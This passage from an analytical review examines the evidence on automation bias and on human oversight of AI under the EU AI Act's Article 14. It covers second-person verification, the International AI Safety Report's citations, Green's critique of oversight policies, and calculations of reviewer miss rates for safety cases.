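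Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" have separately verified it. Annex III, as worded in Statewatch's *Annex I*, excludes systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. The European Commission's example of a system in scope is software that finds public figures in a broadcaster's archive. But EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work, so it may not apply where a false match could lead to an arrest.

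### Do awareness and a second person help?

The awareness duty works only if knowing about automation bias leads people to make fewer errors. The evidence is mixed. Skitka's students still followed 43% of wrong directives after learning about such errors, but warnings reduced errors in Vicente and Matute's experiments.

Awareness may do little for people with strong automation bias, because they have already looked at the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) that seems to show this form of the bias. Among participants who had judged another player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated anyway without advice, compared with 44% when supposed AI advice encouraged it. Advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect.

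Awareness also can't help people who already disagree with a system but are penalized for saying so. Jovchevski and colleagues describe doctors who risk a reputation as "overprescribers" if they depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that monitors prescriptions. Awareness can't help people who have no time to check, either. Article 14 doesn't mention workload or penalties for disagreement.

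The case for a second person depends on how often both people make the same mistake. Suppose that each checker wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. The share that gets past both is

0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

where r is the correlation between their errors. If their errors are independent (r = 0), only 4% of false matches get through. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% do, and if the two always err together, the second person adds nothing. Two people who look at the same blurred photograph beside the same AI suggestion will probably share many of their errors. The rule also has a cost. If each checker wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, and does so independently, the pair will block 19% of them.

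No experiment covered so far tests this rule directly. Adding a co-pilot made no detectable difference in Skitka's experiment, but the co-pilots were also doing arithmetic. In the tie-breaker method that Berger and colleagues studied, the AI and one person can outvote the other person, whereas under Article 14 a single refusal blocks the match. Their data suggest that the second person's skill matters. Compared with ordinary AI advice, a tie-breaker from the most accurate third of participants raised accuracy by about 6 to 17 percentage points, while one from the least accurate third lowered it by 1 to 3. This supports the requirement for competence, provided someone tests that competence.

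### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss automation bias in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises research for governments and makes no specific policy recommendations. They therefore need to show only that the bias occurs with AI in some settings. Apart from an experiment on how writing with a chatbot shifts people's opinions, their passage and its list of remedies cite 16 works on the subject:

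- To define the bias, they cite a think-tank report by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) and Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment in nine countries.
- For older automation, they cite an experiment on accountability by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) and the journal version of Goddard's review, the source of the 26% figure.
- For decisions with AI, they cite Dratsch's mammography experiment, Qazi's randomised trial of chatbot advice, an empirical study of decision support by Kücking and colleagues (2024), and a perspective article by Ohde and colleagues (2025) on the burden of reviewing chatbot text.
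- For causes and variation, they cite reviews by Lyell and Coiera (2017) and by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), and Beck's experiment with greenhouse gas figures.
- For remedies, they cite a literature review by Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), Nourani and colleagues (2020) and Park and colleagues (2019), and a proposal by Hunter and colleagues (2024) for "reliance drills" to monitor whether staff rely too much on AI.

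Most of the wording is suitably cautious. Bengio and colleagues write that "there is evidence" of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, and that its size and persistence "appear to vary". For the first claim they cite Dratsch and Qazi, but neither study had a baseline without AI. Jabbour's experiment with hospital clinicians did, and would have supported that claim better.

Bengio and colleagues word one claim too strongly when they call people's preference for mental shortcuts "a strong predictor" of automation bias. They cite Skitka's 2000 experiment and Parasuraman and Manzey's review, but Jovchevski and colleagues use the same two works to illustrate competing explanations. Skitka's group attributed the errors to saving mental effort, while Parasuraman and Manzey attributed them to too much trust in the system. Parasuraman and Manzey also found little evidence on whether people who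 follow wrong advice ignore contrary information or give it too little weight.

Two of the summary's examples need more context. Bengio and colleagues report that Beck's participants corrected fewer AI errors when correcting took extra effort, but omit that the participants' overall accuracy was about the same. The summary also gives the drop in polyp detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres as "approximately 6%", but it was 6 percentage points, a fall of about a fifth. AI has not been proven to have caused this drop, though a reader of the summary could easily think it had.

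Bengio and colleagues write that slow, deliberate thinking "can counteract" mental shortcuts, but caution that the usefulness of such remedies depends heavily on the context. Buçinca's experiment supports the first claim, although a later experiment on psychiatric risk found no benefit from forced reflection.

### Automated decisions and AI agents

Public bodies also use systems that decide cases with little human involvement. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published guidance on overseeing these systems. It describes them as systems that "not only execute tasks but also make decisions" affecting people's lives and rights (EDPS, 2025). Overseeing such a system is often closer to watching gauges than to weighing a recommendation, so it depends on people noticing problems that the system doesn't flag. Fewer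 experiments have tested whether people miss such problems (omission errors) than whether they follow wrong advice.

AI agents raise a similar problem, because a person may have to approve a long series of actions, very few of them harmful. Article 14 has no separate rule for this. If an agent is part of a high-risk system, the general duties apply, including the duty to let a person override or stop it. The July 2026 amendment on EUR-Lex mentions "Agentic AI", but in a list of codes for the kinds of system an assessment body is qualified to assess. Any rule that relies on people approving each action would need evidence that they still read the requests after the first few hundred. The survey of software developers described earlier gives some reason to doubt this, since those who found supervision demanding were more likely to report approving code they didn't fully understand.

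### Green's case against human-oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that these policies can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policy documents: 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about two controversial kinds of risk score in the United States. He defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision.

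He concludes from the research that people can't reliably do what these policies require of them. He argues that the presence of a human therefore gives flawed algorithms a legitimacy they don't deserve. An agency can adopt a poor tool because someone will supposedly check it, and when the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the frontline worker.

Green proposes letting agencies use algorithms with oversight, rather than banning them or leaving them unsupervised. An agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. It could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

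Some field evidence counts against his first step. His survey includes the risk score that child-welfare staff use in Allegheny County, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found that those staff were less likely to follow the score when a software fault had made it wrong. The judge in the Wisconsin trial also often disagreed with the recommendations, and on average had good reason to. Green's test is whether oversight is reliable, and neither result shows that it is. But an overseer who catches four errors in ten still does some good if she doesn't reject too many correct answers.

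Whether four in ten is enough depends on what the oversight is for. Oversight at that level may be worth adding to a tool that is already acceptable, but it can't justify a tool that would be unacceptable without it. The EU could argue that its Act uses oversight as an addition, because Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements. Green's objection would still apply if regulators or buyers began to treat the human check as a reason to accept weaker systems.

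The second step is a claim about institutions, and experiments on advice-taking don't test it. Researchers could test it by asking officials to assess the same flawed tool with and without a promise of human review, and comparing how many approve it. People can also shift blame onto the tool. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom didn't think risk scores were especially reliable but preferred to use them because the scores reduced their own professional risk.

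Green's standard could also keep out some tools that would improve on unaided officials, because few tools have been through a trial of human oversight. Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad tool could do and how hard it would be to withdraw.

### Three uses of the same evidence

Much of the disagreement about whether the evidence is "good enough" comes from people using it for different purposes.

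To show that a risk exists, researchers need a sound comparison between people given wrong advice and similar people without it, preferably repeated by another team. The participants needn't closely resemble the eventual users, and the estimated effect can be off by a factor of two. Showing that people can make this error is reason enough to warn users and to look for it elsewhere, since an unnecessary warning does little harm.

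A safety case needs much more. Bengio and colleagues define it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. If the argument relies on human review, it needs a number for that system and those reviewers:

errors that get through = decisions × AI error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 100 wrong. If reviewers miss 10% of those errors, 10 get through, and if they miss half, 50 do. An average from other studies can't establish the miss rate in this workplace. The developer could plan for the highest miss rate in the prediction interval or measure the rate directly, for instance by planting errors in drills. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 10% of errors, they would have to catch 29 planted errors out of 29, and for a limit of 1%, 299 out of 299.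 These figures apply only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, and the confidence would be lower if the drills tested a handful of reviewers many times.

Safety cases can also go wrong by treating the AI and the reviewer as independent layers of protection. If an AI errs in 5% of cases and a person working alone errs in 20%, independent errors would coincide in 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.2, about half the figure found on the AI safety questions, they would coincide in 2.7%, even before the AI's advice influenced the reviewer.

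Choosing a remedy requires a different comparison, between people who have the remedy and people who don't, that measures separately how often each group follows right and wrong advice. Knowing how often staff follow wrong advice doesn't show whether training would help. A trial can also show that one screen design works better than another without establishing how large the risk is in any particular hospital.

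The strength of evidence a remedy needs depends on what people change because of the remedy. A hospital can reasonably add an inexpensive warning on modest evidence if it changes nothing else. But if it cites the warning as its reason for removing a second doctor, it needs evidence that the warning catches at least as many errors as the doctor did.
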